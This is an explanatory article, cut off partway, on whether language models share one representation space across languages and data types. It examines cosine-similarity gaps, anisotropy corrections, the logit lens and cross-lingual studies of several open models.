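# Do language models share one space of meaning across languages, images, sound and code? The evidence from cosine similarity of paired and unpaired data

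## The hypothesis and the similarity test

According to the semantic hub hypothesis, a language model gives inputs with the same meaning similar internal vectors (lists of numbers), even when the inputs are different types of data. An English sentence would lie close to its Chinese translation, for example, and a photograph close to its caption. A language model is a neural network that has learned to predict the next piece of a text. Many current models can process several data types, such as English, Chinese, Python code and arithmetic, and can also process images or sound with an added component. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) proposed the idea and supported it with experiments on text, code, images and sound. The paper was published in 2025 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

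Suppose researchers have worked out how a model represents a concept in English text. If the hypothesis is right, the finding should also help them read or change that concept in the model when the input is Korean text or a picture. If each data type has its own part of the model, they have to start again for each one.

Researchers can test the hypothesis only on models whose vectors they can access, which excludes closed commercial models. Most of the evidence therefore comes from models whose weights anyone can download, usually with no more than about 14 billion parameters.

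### From an input to a vector

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector for each one, a list of typically one to five thousand numbers. These vectors pass through a stack of layers (32 in the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3). In each layer, an attention step passes information between positions in the input. In models that write text from left to right, each position receives information only from earlier ones. A feed-forward step then transforms the vector at each position separately. The layer adds the results of both steps to the vector that came in.

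A hidden state is the vector at one position after a given layer. After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state by an output matrix, which has one row per token in the vocabulary, to get a probability for every possible next token. Applying the same output step to an earlier layer is called the logit lens, and it shows which word the hidden state is closest to at that layer. An image is split into a row of patches, each patch is converted into a vector of the right length, and the layers then process these vectors in the same way as the vectors for words.

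An English sentence of twenty tokens has twenty hidden states at each layer, and its Chinese translation may have fourteen. To compare the two sentences, researchers need a single vector for each, called an input vector, which they usually compute in one of two ways.

One method is to take the hidden state at the last position, which in a left-to-right model is the only position that can attend to the whole input. Wu and colleagues use this method. They noticed that models trained mainly on English tend to switch back to English after a Chinese sentence ends, which would affect the hidden state they wanted to measure. A model is less likely to change language in the middle of a sentence, so they appended "This represents" to each English sentence and the Chinese equivalent to each Chinese one.

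The other way is mean-pooling, which averages the hidden states over all positions. Park, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs*, a study of questions that mix two languages, write it as

r(q) = (1 / |C|) × the sum of h(t) over all positions t in C,

where h(t) is the hidden state at position t and C holds the positions of the question itself. They leave out the instructions and formatting markers around the question, because every input has those in common and they would make all inputs look alike.

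The choice between the template and mean pooling affects how to interpret a similarity. With the template, the last position holds only the vector for "represents" before the first layer, and that vector is the same for every English sentence. Matching and non-matching sentences therefore start with equal similarity, and any difference between them at a later layer came in through attention. A mean-pooled vector is already an average of word vectors before the first layer, so two inputs that share a name or a number are more similar from the start.

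### One shared space or several

Wu and colleagues start from an idealised model in which early layers map an input to a representation of its meaning, middle layers compute with that representation, and late layers convert the result into the output's data type. This leaves open how the middle layers arrange the different data types. Stated informally, the hypothesis is that M(x) ≈ M(y) whenever x and y have the same meaning, even if x is Chinese and y is English, where M(x) is the vector for input x at some layer.

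The name comes from the hub-and-spoke model of the human brain, which Karalyn Patterson and colleagues proposed in 2007. In this model, a hub in the anterior temporal lobe integrates and stores meanings that reach it from "spokes" such as the visual and auditory cortex. Some evidence from bilinguals fits the model. *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation* (2026) cites a 2014 brain-imaging experiment in which researchers could classify spoken animal concepts across Dutch and English from activity in the left anterior temporal lobe of bilinguals.

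Wu and colleagues contrast their hypothesis with an alternative in which a model represents each data type in a separate subspace, a set of directions within the full space of vectors. The transformer architecture would allow this. A model with four thousand dimensions could use one thousand for English, another thousand for Chinese and another thousand for code, in effect running several models side by side.

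There are also intermediate positions between these two. *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation*, which examines Meta's translation model NLLB-200, describes the vector of a concept in a given language as the sum of a part for the concept, a constant shift for the language, and a remainder specific to that concept in that language. In this account, languages share meanings, but each language's vectors are shifted to a different place. Evidence from brain activity suggests a similar mix. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) sorted a model's parameters into a core that matters for every language and smaller sets that matter mainly for one, then disabled them and measured how well the model's vectors still predicted brain activity. Disabling one language's set harmed predictions most for native speakers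 of that language, but consistently less than disabling the core did. The paper interprets this as a dominant shared backbone with specialised adjustments embedded in it.

An older line of work takes two separately trained models, such as one for text and one for images, and finds a mathematical transformation that aligns their vectors. Wu and colleagues make the stronger claim that the vectors within a single model lie near one another without any transformation. Their test may not be able to tell these two situations apart, and the second worked example below bears on this.

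(The hypothesis also has a second half: the shared space should be readable in the model's dominant language, the one that makes up most of its training text, usually English. That half needs the logit lens and does not enter into the similarity test.)

### Cosine similarity and the similarity gap

The standard measure of closeness between two vectors is cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖).

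The numerator is the dot product, which multiplies the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results. The denominator is the product of their lengths. The quotient depends only on the angle between the vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

A cosine of 0.3, taken by itself, says little. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, vectors drawn evenly from all directions have cosines that scatter around 0 with a standard deviation of 1/√4096, or about 0.016, so 0.3 would be an extraordinary resemblance. In a space where all vectors crowd together, 0.3 could be unusually low. Wu and colleagues therefore gave up on absolute values and turned to a comparison. Take an item x, its partner y in another data type, and an unrelated item u of the same data type as y. The hypothesis predicts

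sim(M(x), M(y)) > sim(M(x), M(u)).

If x is an English sentence, its Chinese translation should be closer to it than another Chinese sentence, u, is. Because u always has the same data type as x's partner, in this case the translation, x is never compared with a second English sentence.

In practice the test goes like this:

1. Choose a set of pairs with the same meaning, one item from each data type: sentences and translations, or images and captions.
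2. Run every item through the model on its own and record its input vector after a given layer.
3. Compute the cosine similarity of each pair and average over all pairs.
4. Match items of the two data types at random, compute those cosines, and average them as well. This second average is the baseline.
5. Subtract the baseline from the paired average. The difference is the similarity gap.
6. Repeat for every layer, with a fresh baseline each time.

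We can arrange all the cosines in a square grid, with English sentences down the side and Chinese ones along the top, in the same order. The paired similarities are then on the diagonal and the unpaired ones are in the other cells, so the gap is the average of the diagonal minus the average of the other cells.

The test can provide some evidence against the rival view. Suppose English inputs use only the first two coordinates of a four-dimensional space and Chinese inputs use only the last two. Each term in the dot product of an English vector and a Chinese vector is then zero, so the cosine is 0 for paired and unpaired inputs alike, and the gap is 0 at every layer. A gap clearly above zero rules out this arrangement. Drawing further conclusions from the gap is harder. With thousands of pairs, even a tiny gap can be well outside the range expected by chance, so we also need to judge how large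 the gap is, which requires something to compare it with.

### Anisotropy, or why gaps are not on one scale

The vectors in a transformer are unevenly spread in direction. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured this in three early models, ELMo, BERT and GPT-2, by averaging the cosines between the vectors of randomly chosen words. If the vectors were evenly spread, the average would be 0. It was well above 0 in every layer above the input, and close to 1 in the last layer of GPT-2. This unevenness is called anisotropy, and it can be pictured as all the vectors lying in a narrow cone.

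Ethayarajh illustrates why cosines need to be compared with those of random pairs. In his example, a word's vectors in different sentences have an average cosine of 0.95, but randomly chosen words in the same layer average 0.99. The word's own occurrences are therefore less alike than random words are, which means the word changes a lot with its context, although 0.95 alone would suggest that it hardly changes. He therefore estimated the random-pair cosine separately for each layer and subtracted it. The baseline of Wu and colleagues serves the same purpose, with pairs drawn across two data types.

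Subtraction repairs the direction of the comparison. It leaves the size of the result at the mercy of the cone, as a small example shows. Take three vectors in three dimensions:

- an item x = (10, 1, 0),
- its partner y = (10, 0.8, 0.6),
- an unrelated item u = (10, 0, −1).

All three vectors have length √101. The dot product of x and y is 100.8 and that of x and u is 100, so the cosines are 100.8/101 = 0.998 and 100/101 = 0.990. The paired and unrelated items therefore have almost the same cosine similarity to x.

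Now suppose that the average over a large sample of inputs is (10, 0, 0). The first coordinate is common to every input and carries no information about x in particular. Mean-centring subtracts this average from every vector, leaving (0, 1, 0) for x, (0, 0.8, 0.6) for y and (0, 0, −1) for u. The cosine with x is now 0.8 for y, its pair, and 0 for u, the unrelated item. The large first coordinate had hidden how much more x resembles y than it resembles u.

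The similarity gap computed from the raw cosines is 0.998 − 0.990, or about 0.008. Dividing the gap by its largest possible value recovers the true size. No cosine exceeds 1, so the largest possible gap is 1 minus the baseline, here 1/101. The exact gap is 0.8/101, and (0.8/101) ÷ (1/101) = 0.8. Park and colleagues use this correction, written (s − μ) / (1 − μ), where s is the raw cosine and μ is the random-pair cosine for the same model and layer.

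Ranking two layers by their gaps can even put them in the wrong order. Suppose a second layer has a much smaller common coordinate, 2 instead of 10, and its partners resemble each other less, as in x = (2, 1, 0), y = (2, 0.3, 0.954) and u = (2, 0, −1).

| Common coordinate | Paired cosine | Unpaired cosine | Similarity gap | Gap ÷ (1 − baseline) | Paired cosine after mean-centring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
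| 10 | 0.998 | 0.990 | 0.008 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.06 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The second layer has a gap more than seven times as large, but a resemblance less than half as strong. Researchers usually present the test as a curve of gaps over layers, and that curve depends on both how well the partners match and how narrow the cone is at each layer. Comparisons between models have the same problem. Park and colleagues found random-pair cosines between 0.79 and 0.98 in ten recent models. A centred similarity of 0.8 would appear as a gap of about 0.16 in the model with the lowest random-pair cosine and less than 0.02 in the model with the highest.

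Neither correction solves the problem completely. Division gives exactly the centred cosine only in cases like the one above, where the vectors are equally long, their deviations from the mean are at right angles to it, and unrelated deviations are at right angles to each other. Division also magnifies noise. With a baseline of 0.99, an error of 0.001 in a measured cosine changes the normalised value by 0.1. Park and colleagues returned to raw cosines for their layer-by-layer plots because normalising can over-amplify layers where μ is close to 1. In one of their conditions, which used questions mixing English and Toba Batak, an Indonesian language, the normalised similarity to the English version exceeded that to the Toba Batak version by 4.4 on average, although two actual cosines can differ by at most 2.

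Mean-centring removes only what all vectors have in common, so it can leave a few coordinates that are very large and vary from input to input. Timkey and van Schijndel, in *All Bark and No Bite* (2021), split the cosine into the contributions of single coordinates, a_i b_i / (‖a‖ ‖b‖) for coordinate i, and found that a few "rogue" dimensions dominate the total. In the first example above, the first coordinate contributes 0.990 of the paired cosine of 0.998. Subtracting the mean removes this contribution because the coordinate is constant, but a rogue coordinate that swings between −10 and 10 would remain.

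Centring also means that an average random-pair cosine near 0 no longer shows that the vectors are evenly spread. Rudman and colleagues point out in *IsoScore* (2021) that this average falls towards 0 after centring, whatever the shape of the cloud. For example, if points lie on a single line through the origin, half on each side, their cosines are all 1 or −1 and average about 0, although the points could hardly be less evenly spread. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, recommend reporting any geometric score with the random-pair cosine of the original vectors and the number of dimensions that the vectors effectively occupy.

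### Passing the test with two separate clouds

Anisotropy is a problem of scale, and one could hope to correct for it. A different weakness lies in the inequality itself. Take two English items and their Chinese partners:

- English: (3, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 1)
- Chinese: (−3, 1, 0) and (−3, 0, 1)

The first coordinate marks the language and the other two encode the meaning. Each vector has a squared length of 10. The first English item and its partner have a dot product of −9 + 1 = −8, so their cosine is −0.8. The same English item and the unrelated Chinese item have a dot product of −9, so their cosine is −0.9. Since −0.8 is greater than −0.9, the inequality holds for this item, and by symmetry it holds for the others, so the model passes the test.

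Yet the two English items, which have different meanings, have a cosine of 0.9. The English and Chinese vectors each form a tight cloud, and the two clouds lie on opposite sides of the origin. They pass the test because they have the same internal layout, meaning that the step from the first meaning to the second is the same in both languages.

The similarity gap would not change if the model moved the Chinese cloud on top of the English one. The Chinese vectors would then be (3, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 1), the paired cosine would be 1 and the unpaired cosine 0.9, and the gap would still be 0.1. The language coordinate adds the same amount to the paired and unpaired dot products, so it cancels in the subtraction. As long as the vectors keep their lengths, the gap does not depend on the distance between the clouds.

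A raw cosine of −0.8 shows that the paired items are not close, but anisotropy can hide this. If we add a common coordinate of 10 to the front of all four vectors, the first English item becomes (10, 3, 1, 0) and its partner becomes (10, −3, 1, 0). The paired cosine rises to 0.84 and the unpaired one to 0.83. Both look like evidence of a shared space, but the clouds are as far apart as before, and the cosine between the two English items is now 0.99.

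Whether such a model has a semantic hub depends on how strictly one defines "near". The two languages in the example use the same directions for the same meanings, which a strict separation into subspaces would not allow, and one direction could be used to find or shift a meaning in both. But under the hypothesis as stated, inputs with the same meaning lie near one another, and here each input's nearest neighbour is an unrelated sentence in its own language. The two clouds coincide only after a shift, and Wu and colleagues say their models do not need that sort of alignment step.

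This arrangement is the sum of concept and language shift from *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation*, with the remainder set to zero. Chang and colleagues found something like it in XLM-R, an older multilingual model, in *The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations* (2022). After they subtracted each language's mean, the languages occupied similar regions, and the differences between the means carried information about the language, such as its vocabulary.

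The paired cosine therefore also depends on which mean one subtracts. Centring the four example vectors on their joint mean leaves the clouds apart, with a paired cosine of −0.89. Centring each language on its own mean makes the two vectors in every pair identical, with a cosine of 1. Centring by language removes any separation between the clouds, so one cannot tell from the resulting cosine whether they were separated before.

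A retrieval test uses the same vectors but is stricter. It checks whether an item's true partner is the most similar of all candidates, whereas the similarity gap only requires partners to be more similar than unrelated items are on average. Suppose an English sentence has a cosine of 0.6 with its Chinese translation and cosines of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.1 with three unrelated Chinese sentences. The unrelated cosines average 0.3, so the gap for this sentence is 0.3, but retrieval returns the unrelated sentence with the cosine of 0.7.

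The outcome of a retrieval test depends on the pool of candidates. Roy, Constant and colleagues (2020), in *LAReQA*, drew the relevant line. Under weak alignment, an item's nearest neighbour in the other language is its proper match. Under strong alignment, the match must also be closer than irrelevant items in the item's own language. Gaschi and colleagues explain the difference in *Multilingual Transformer Encoders* (2022) with single words. In a weakly aligned model, English "fast" is closer to French "rapide" than English "slow" is, but French "lent", which means slow, may be closer to "rapide" than either of them. They score strong alignment as the share of items i for which

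cos(x_i, y_i) > the largest cos(x_i, x_j) with j ≠ i,

where x_i and y_i are partners and the x_j are the other items in x_i's own language. For weak alignment the competitors are the other y_j. The two clouds in the example score 100 percent on weak alignment and 0 on strong alignment.

Real models have the same problem. Roy and colleagues built a pool of candidate answers in 11 languages and had versions of mBERT, a multilingual model from Google, rank the whole pool for each question. They scored the rankings by mean average precision, which is 1 when all the correct answers, in every language, come first. A version fine-tuned on English questions and answers scored 0.29. Another, trained on all 11 languages but always with question and answer in the same language, scored only 0.23 and strongly tended to rank wrong answers in the question's language above right answers in another. Most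 of this came from how the training contrasted right answers with wrong ones. The right answer was always in the question's language and many of the wrong ones were not, so language alone often distinguished them. Grouping the same examples so that every contrast stayed within one language raised the score to 0.52. Training on question-answer pairs that crossed languages raised it to 0.66.

That last version did worse than others on the narrower task of finding answers in the question's own language, which suggests that strong alignment is a separate property that better matching doesn't automatically bring. *Discovering Low-rank Subspaces for Language-agnostic Multilingual Representations* (2024) used the same benchmark and found that centring the vectors improved retrieval from the mixed pool, as one would expect if part of the bias came from a constant shift for each language that moved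 right answers away from the question.

Strong alignment also seems to be the better indicator of a model's abilities. A model that learns a task from examples in one language can often perform it in others, and *Exploring the Relationship between Alignment and Cross-lingual Transfer in Multilingual Transformers* (2023) reports that this ability correlates more closely with strong alignment than with weak alignment.

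## English and Chinese translations in four language models

Wu and colleagues began with translations, the pairs of items from different data types that come closest to having the same meaning. They ran 5,260 pairs of English and Chinese sentences from a collection of professionally translated news text through four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Meta's Llama-2 and Llama-3 were trained mainly on English text, and Baichuan-2 mainly on Chinese. BLOOM, from the BigScience research collaboration, was trained on a fairly even mixture of languages.

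Wu and colleagues added "This represents" or its Chinese equivalent after each sentence and used the hidden state at the last position as the input vector. Without the phrase, a Chinese sentence and its translation could have similar last hidden states only because the model was about to produce English after both. They also tried other phrases and got similar results.

### The gap between translations and random pairs

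The raw cosines between translations were high, which anisotropy and the shared endings could explain. But after Wu and colleagues subtracted each layer's baseline, translations were still more similar than random pairs, most clearly in the middle layers. BLOOM also showed this difference between translations and random pairs, although it has no dominant language.

The gap in cosine similarity between paired and unpaired sentences is evidence against strictly separate subspaces for English and Chinese, but it doesn't measure how much of a sentence's meaning the two vectors share. A random Chinese news sentence usually differs from the correct translation in its topic, in the people and places it names, and in its length, so a model that carried over only the topic from one language to the other would still produce a gap. A harder test would use wrong translations that contain the same names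 and words as the right one.

The peak in the middle layers may also partly reflect how narrow the cone of vectors is at each layer, because Wu and colleagues report the gap between paired and unpaired similarities without adjusting for this.

### Reading hidden states with the logit lens

According to the second half of the hypothesis, the shared space lies closest to words of the model's dominant language. To test this, Wu and colleagues used the logit lens, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. For a hidden state h from an intermediate layer, it gives each token w the probability

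p(w | h) = exp(o_w · h) / (the sum of exp(o_v · h) over all tokens v),

where o_w is the row of the output matrix that belongs to token w. The denominator is the same for every token, so w has a higher probability than another token exactly when its row has the larger dot product with h. The method requires no extra training.

In one illustration, the input is the Chinese for "This paper is so hard to", which could continue with the Chinese word for "write". According to the hypothesis, the hidden state of an English-dominant model should be closer to the English word "write" than to the Chinese one in the middle layers, even though the input and expected output are both Chinese.

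In 2024, Chris Wendler and colleagues asked whether Llama-2 works internally in English. They gave the model artificial single-word tasks in other languages, such as repeating or translating a word. In the intermediate layers, the hidden states were closer to English tokens than to tokens of the output language. Wu and colleagues asked whether this also held for ordinary text and for other models.

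The researchers gave Llama-3 the beginnings of 1,000 Chinese passages from Wikipedia. At each layer, they used the logit lens to compare the probability of the actual next Chinese token with that of its English translation, using the translation's first token if it had several. In the early layers, neither token was more probable than one picked at random from the vocabulary. From about layer 17 to layer 31 of the model's 32 layers, the English token was more probable than the Chinese one. The Chinese token overtook it only at the very end of the network.

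Llama-3's tokenizer often splits Chinese text in the middle of words, so many positions were unusable. Wu and colleagues kept a position only if the next token was a complete Chinese word with an English translation in a standard dictionary. In a sentence meaning "Today is a happy day", the tokenizer split the word for "happy" in two, and only the word for "today" passed all the filters. The 1,000 cases are therefore mostly words with a simple English equivalent, and the English lead might be smaller for words that are harder to translate.

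Wu and colleagues avoided this selection in a second measurement, which compared whole languages instead of pairs of words. They counted how often each token occurs in web text in different languages and converted the counts into the probability that a token belongs to a given language. With only two languages, a token that makes up 9 in every 10,000 tokens of English text and 1 in 10,000 of Chinese text would count as 90 percent English. They weighted these values by the tokens' logit-lens probabilities and averaged over all positions to estimate how English or how Chinese the hidden states are at each layer.

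The comparison used 10,000 Wikipedia sentences in English and Chinese. When Llama-2 and Llama-3 processed Chinese, their intermediate layers were closer to English, and only their final layers were closer to Chinese. When Baichuan-2 processed English, its intermediate layers were closer to Chinese and its final layers were closer to English. The 70-billion-parameter models showed much the same pattern as the small ones.

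The reversal in Baichuan-2 rules out the idea that English has some property, such as simple word forms, that draws hidden states towards it in every model. Hidden states appear to be drawn towards whichever language dominated the training text.

### A shared space that is not English

BLOOM does not fit the second claim. No language clearly dominated its intermediate layers, and when Wu and colleagues inspected the closest tokens by hand, most were symbols with no obvious meaning. However, BLOOM's representations of translations were still more similar than those of random pairs.

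The two results are compatible because the tests measure different things. The similarity test compares hidden states with each other, while the logit lens compares them with the rows of the output matrix. An English sentence and its Chinese translation can have nearly the same hidden state even if that state is far from every word's row. In principle, the logit lens could also show English when translations are no more alike than random pairs. This would happen if a model moved every Chinese sentence towards the same few English words regardless of its meaning.

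Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt and colleagues (*LinguaMap*, 2026) found a similar contrast between BLOOM and Alibaba's Qwen3 models. They used exam questions in English, Spanish, French, Arabic, Hindi and Japanese, and estimated the language of the words that the logit lens produced at each layer. In BLOOM, the probability of English stayed below 0.1 when the question was in another language. In the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, English was the most probable language until about layer 55, whatever the language of the question. Even so, the cosines between English questions and their translations were high in the middle layers of both models. They ranged from 0.97 to 0.99 in BLOOM, and from 0.95 to 0.99 in Qwen3 for every language except Hindi, which was just under 0.9.

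These are raw cosines of mean-pooled vectors, so they could be high largely because of anisotropy, the crowding of vectors into a narrow cone that makes even unrelated ones look alike. Park and colleagues found random pairs with average cosines of up to 0.98 in recent models. The fall in BLOOM's last layers, where the cosine with English dropped to 0.36 for Arabic and 0.42 for Hindi, is easier to interpret. Anisotropy can't make similar vectors look different, so the languages do move apart before the model produces its output.

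BLOOM also shows that a high cosine implies little about a model's ability. It solved under 1 percent of the grade-school mathematics problems that Tamo and colleagues gave it, while Qwen3 solved 67 percent.

### How much do models rely on English?

Later work mostly agrees that English has a privileged place in models that learned mainly from English. Tamo and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Lisa Schut and colleagues as further evidence that such models reason in an English-based space even when both the input and the output are in another language. But Chengzhi Zhong and colleagues (2025) found that models trained on a balance of several languages rely on those languages, according to a summary in *Multilinguality of Large Language Models From a Structural Perspective* by Sakajo, Sakai and colleagues (2026). This finding fits Baichuan-2 better than a general rule that models "think in English".

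Claims that models rely on English can also be stronger than the evidence for them. In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) applied the logit lens to models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They gave the models mathematics problems in 11 languages and recorded how high the correct answer ranked at each layer. The curves were very similar in all the languages, which suggests that the models reach the answer in much the same way in each. But the answers are numbers, written identically in every language, so the curves cannot show whether this process relies on English. For evidence that it does, Liu and colleagues use cosine similarities, which have other problems (discussed below).

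The logit lens has limits too. It can only describe a hidden state in terms of the model's vocabulary, even if the state encodes something for which there is no word. It also uses dot products, which grow with the length of a token's row in the output matrix, so tokens with long rows have an advantage unrelated to the hidden state's direction. Liu and colleagues call the method an imperfect probe and use it only to follow changes across the layers of one model. Wu and colleagues chose it because it is simpler than methods that train an additional component to interpret hidden states. Those methods can give richer descriptions, but they risk finding patterns that the extra component learned rather than patterns in the hidden states.

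A model's preference for English can affect its output. Tamo and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B exam questions in various languages with the instructions in English. It answered about 60 percent correctly, but only 8 percent of its responses were in the language of the question. They then trained only the last two layers on prompts of this kind. The share of responses in the right language rose to over 99 percent on subjects the training had not covered, and accuracy rose to 74 percent. The similarities between languages in the middle layers hardly changed, because those layers were frozen. When Tamo and colleagues trained randomly chosen layers instead, accuracy fell below 2 percent. This supports the view that the last layers determine the output language, and that a model can have English-like middle layers and still answer reliably in Hindi.

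Wendler and colleagues raised a different concern, that models might carry biases from text in the dominant language into their answers in other languages. The similarity gap and the logit lens cannot confirm this because they measure where hidden states lie, not which opinions or assumptions come with them.

### Later comparisons of parallel and non-parallel sentences

*The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (Tezuka and Inoue, 2025) repeated the comparison with an unpaired baseline. The three 2026 studies instead give raw cosines as their main similarity results.

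| Study | Models | Languages compared with English | Input vector | Main similarity result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Llama-2, Llama-3, Baichuan-2, BLOOM | Chinese | Last position | Paired against unpaired |
| Tezuka and Inoue | Llama-3 8B, Mistral 7B, Aya Expanse 8B | Japanese, Korean, Dutch, Italian | Last position | Paired against unpaired |
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen2.5 models of 7B, 14B and 32B, trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 | Ten languages, from Spanish to Telugu | Last position of the reasoning so far | Raw cosine |
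| Tamo and colleagues | BLOOM 7.1B, Qwen3 8B and 32B | Spanish, French, Arabic, Hindi, Japanese | Mean-pooled | Raw cosine |
| Sakajo and colleagues | Gemma 3 4B, Qwen3 8B, Olmo 3 7B | German, Chinese, Japanese, Indonesian, Aranese, Guarani, Jinghpaw | Mean-pooled | Raw cosine |

Tezuka and Inoue used 1,000 sentences per language from Tatoeba, a public collection of translated sentences. In all three models and all four languages, the difference in cosine similarity between parallel and non-parallel pairs was small in the first layers, largest in the middle and small again at the end. This extends the result of Wu and colleagues to other languages and two more model families, but the test has the same weakness because the non-parallel sentences were not hard negatives.

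They also used a measure that is less sensitive to the width of the cone. For each English sentence they found the five most similar English sentences, and for its translation the five most similar sentences in the other language. They counted how many of the first five had their translations among the second five. This overlap depends only on the order of the similarities, so a low random-pair cosine does little to raise it. The overlap also peaked in the middle layers, which makes it less likely that the peak in the gap comes from anisotropy alone. The overlap was higher for Dutch and Italian than for Japanese and Korean.

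The overlap does not show whether the languages occupy the same region, since each sentence's neighbours come from its own language. Two languages could lie on opposite sides of the origin and still have perfect overlap. To see where the languages lie, Tezuka and Inoue plotted the hidden states along the two directions in which they varied most. The languages started apart, moved together towards the middle layers and separated again at the end. Dutch and Italian stayed near English throughout, but Japanese and Korean did not fully merge with it even in the middle. The plot leaves out most of the space's dimensions, but it fits shared meanings with a shift for each language better than a single hub where all languages coincide.

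Tezuka and Inoue then looked for the parts of the model that bring the languages together. The feed-forward step of each layer consists of many neurons, each of which adds its own fixed vector to the hidden state, scaled by the neuron's activity. For each language, they picked the 1,000 neurons (0.2 percent of all neurons) in the first 20 layers that did most to move its hidden states towards the midpoint between that language and English. Setting the activity of these neurons to zero sharply reduced the gap between parallel and non-parallel sentences. Doing the same to 1,000 random neurons from the same layers had almost no effect.

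This is a little surprising, because the neurons were selected for shifting a whole language, and shifting all of one language's vectors by the same amount leaves the similarity gap unchanged as long as the vectors keep their lengths. So these neurons probably also help to place individual meanings, or else switching them off pushes all the vectors into a narrower cone. The change in the raw gap is not enough to distinguish these explanations.

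Tezuka and Inoue also tested Llama-3 on factual questions that it had originally answered fairly well, with average scores of about 0.65 out of 1 for word overlap with the correct answer. Without the selected neurons, the score fell by 0.49 in Italian and 0.41 in Dutch, but by only 0.15 in Japanese and 0.06 in Korean. Yet part of the similarity gap remained in Italian and Dutch. If losing the gap had lowered the scores, one would expect the larger drops in Japanese and Korean. The neurons clearly matter for answering questions, but perhaps for reasons other than the alignment between languages.

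(Tezuka and Inoue assume from earlier work that the shared space is centred on English and use that assumption to select the neurons, so their results are not independent evidence for it.)

### Well-resourced and poorly-resourced languages

Liu and colleagues report that the shared space works best for the languages with the most training text. They had their models reason through mathematics problems in each language, cut the reasoning off at various points, and compared the last hidden state with the corresponding one in English. In the 32-billion-parameter model, similarity to English was consistently higher for well-resourced languages, including Chinese and Russian, which do not use the Latin alphabet. It was lower for Japanese and Telugu.

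The models also found answers earlier in well-resourced languages. Averaged over the points at which Liu and colleagues cut off the reasoning, the same model scored 0.75 on grade-school problems in English and 0.38 in Swahili. Hidden states might therefore be similar only because the model has reached the same correct answer in both languages. To check this, Liu and colleagues separated the problems the model solved from those it didn't. In German, similarity to English was almost as high for unsolved problems as for solved ones, while in Thai it was higher for solved problems. Swahili had low similarity to English in both groups and was relatively closer to the other languages.

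That check deals with shared answers, but two other explanations remain. The model wrote its own reasoning in each language, so the English and Swahili texts were not translations of each other. Halfway through, one might be setting up an equation while the other is still restating the problem, and a lower cosine could reflect that difference. Liu and colleagues also did not compare the hidden states with those from reasoning about an unrelated English problem. German hidden states might be close to English ones whatever the problem. They note that relatedness between languages may explain part of the pattern.

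Sakajo and colleagues found almost no such difference in cosine similarity between languages. They used 997 sentences and their translations, including translations into three languages that the models have barely learned: Aranese (Pyrenees), Guarani (South America) and Jinghpaw (Myanmar and its neighbours). In the middle layers of Gemma 3 and Qwen3, the cosine similarity with English was close to 0.9 for every language.

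The models were much better at translating some of these languages than others. On BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 that measures overlap with a reference translation, Gemma 3 scored 35 from German into English and 1.2 from Jinghpaw. Sakajo and colleagues take the high cosines as a sign that the model aligns meanings across languages, but this is hard to believe for Jinghpaw. A model that can hardly translate a sentence has probably not represented its meaning well. It is more likely that mean-pooled vectors in these layers have a cosine of around 0.9 whatever the sentences mean. An unpaired baseline would test this directly by checking whether Jinghpaw sentences are as close to random English sentences as to their own translations.

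In Olmo 3, however, which was trained mainly on English, raw cosine similarity to English was lower for the three low-resource languages than for the others. Raw cosine can therefore indicate that a language is unfamiliar to a model, but not reliably.

Sakajo and colleagues did find a difference in the multilingual models with another measure. They linked the tokens of each sentence into a tree according to how close their hidden states were, then counted the edits needed to turn one language's tree into another's. Trees for German, Chinese, Japanese and Indonesian were fairly close to the English ones, and trees for the three low-resource languages were further away. Some of this distance may come from the tokenizer, which splits text in unfamiliar languages into more tokens. Turning a tree of 60 tokens into one of 30 takes at least 30 deletions, however similar their arrangement. Sakajo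 and colleagues divide the number of edits by the length of the longer sentence, but the distance in this example would still be at least 0.5.

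## Arithmetic and logical formulas: separating meaning from shared words

A sentence and its translation usually share more than their meaning. Both may contain the same names and figures, and most words in one have an equivalent in the other. If the vectors for equivalent words, such as "cake" and its Chinese translation, are already similar before the first layer, then averaging the word vectors in each sentence will make translations more alike than random pairs, even though averaging ignores grammar and word order. A similarity gap therefore doesn't show that a model has combined the words into the meaning of a sentence.

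Shared vocabulary also affects how a model arranges its vectors during training. *False Friends Are Not Foes* (2025) describes models trained on two languages with different amounts of shared vocabulary. Tokens with similar meanings in both languages had more similar vectors than tokens with dissimilar meanings. The difference was between 1.3 and 5.1 standard deviations when the languages shared the tokens with similar meanings, but only 0.5 to 1.0 when they shared no tokens at all. Some alignment therefore arises without common words, but common words make it much stronger. (They can even produce a gap in an untrained network, as a later section explains.)

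Wu and colleagues tried to separate meaning from words in two ways. They compared arithmetic expressions that have the same value but contain different numbers, and they changed the meaning of logical formulas while keeping the words the same.

### Arithmetic expressions

The expressions were sums and products such as "5+3", with results of at most two digits and a single digit as the second number. There are 846 such sums and 277 such products. Wu and colleagues translated each one into English and compared every numeric expression with every English one, in three groups:

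| Group | Example | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Exact translation | "5+3" and "five plus three" | 1,123 |
| Same value | "5+3" and "two plus six" | 13,293 |
| Different value | "5+3" and "four plus nine" | 1,247,836 |

Exact translations had the highest cosine similarity, followed by other pairs with the same value and then pairs with different values. The high similarity of exact translations is weak evidence for a shared space of meaning. As Wu and colleagues point out, a numeral and its English word already have similar vectors before the first layer, so averaging the word vectors would also give a high similarity.

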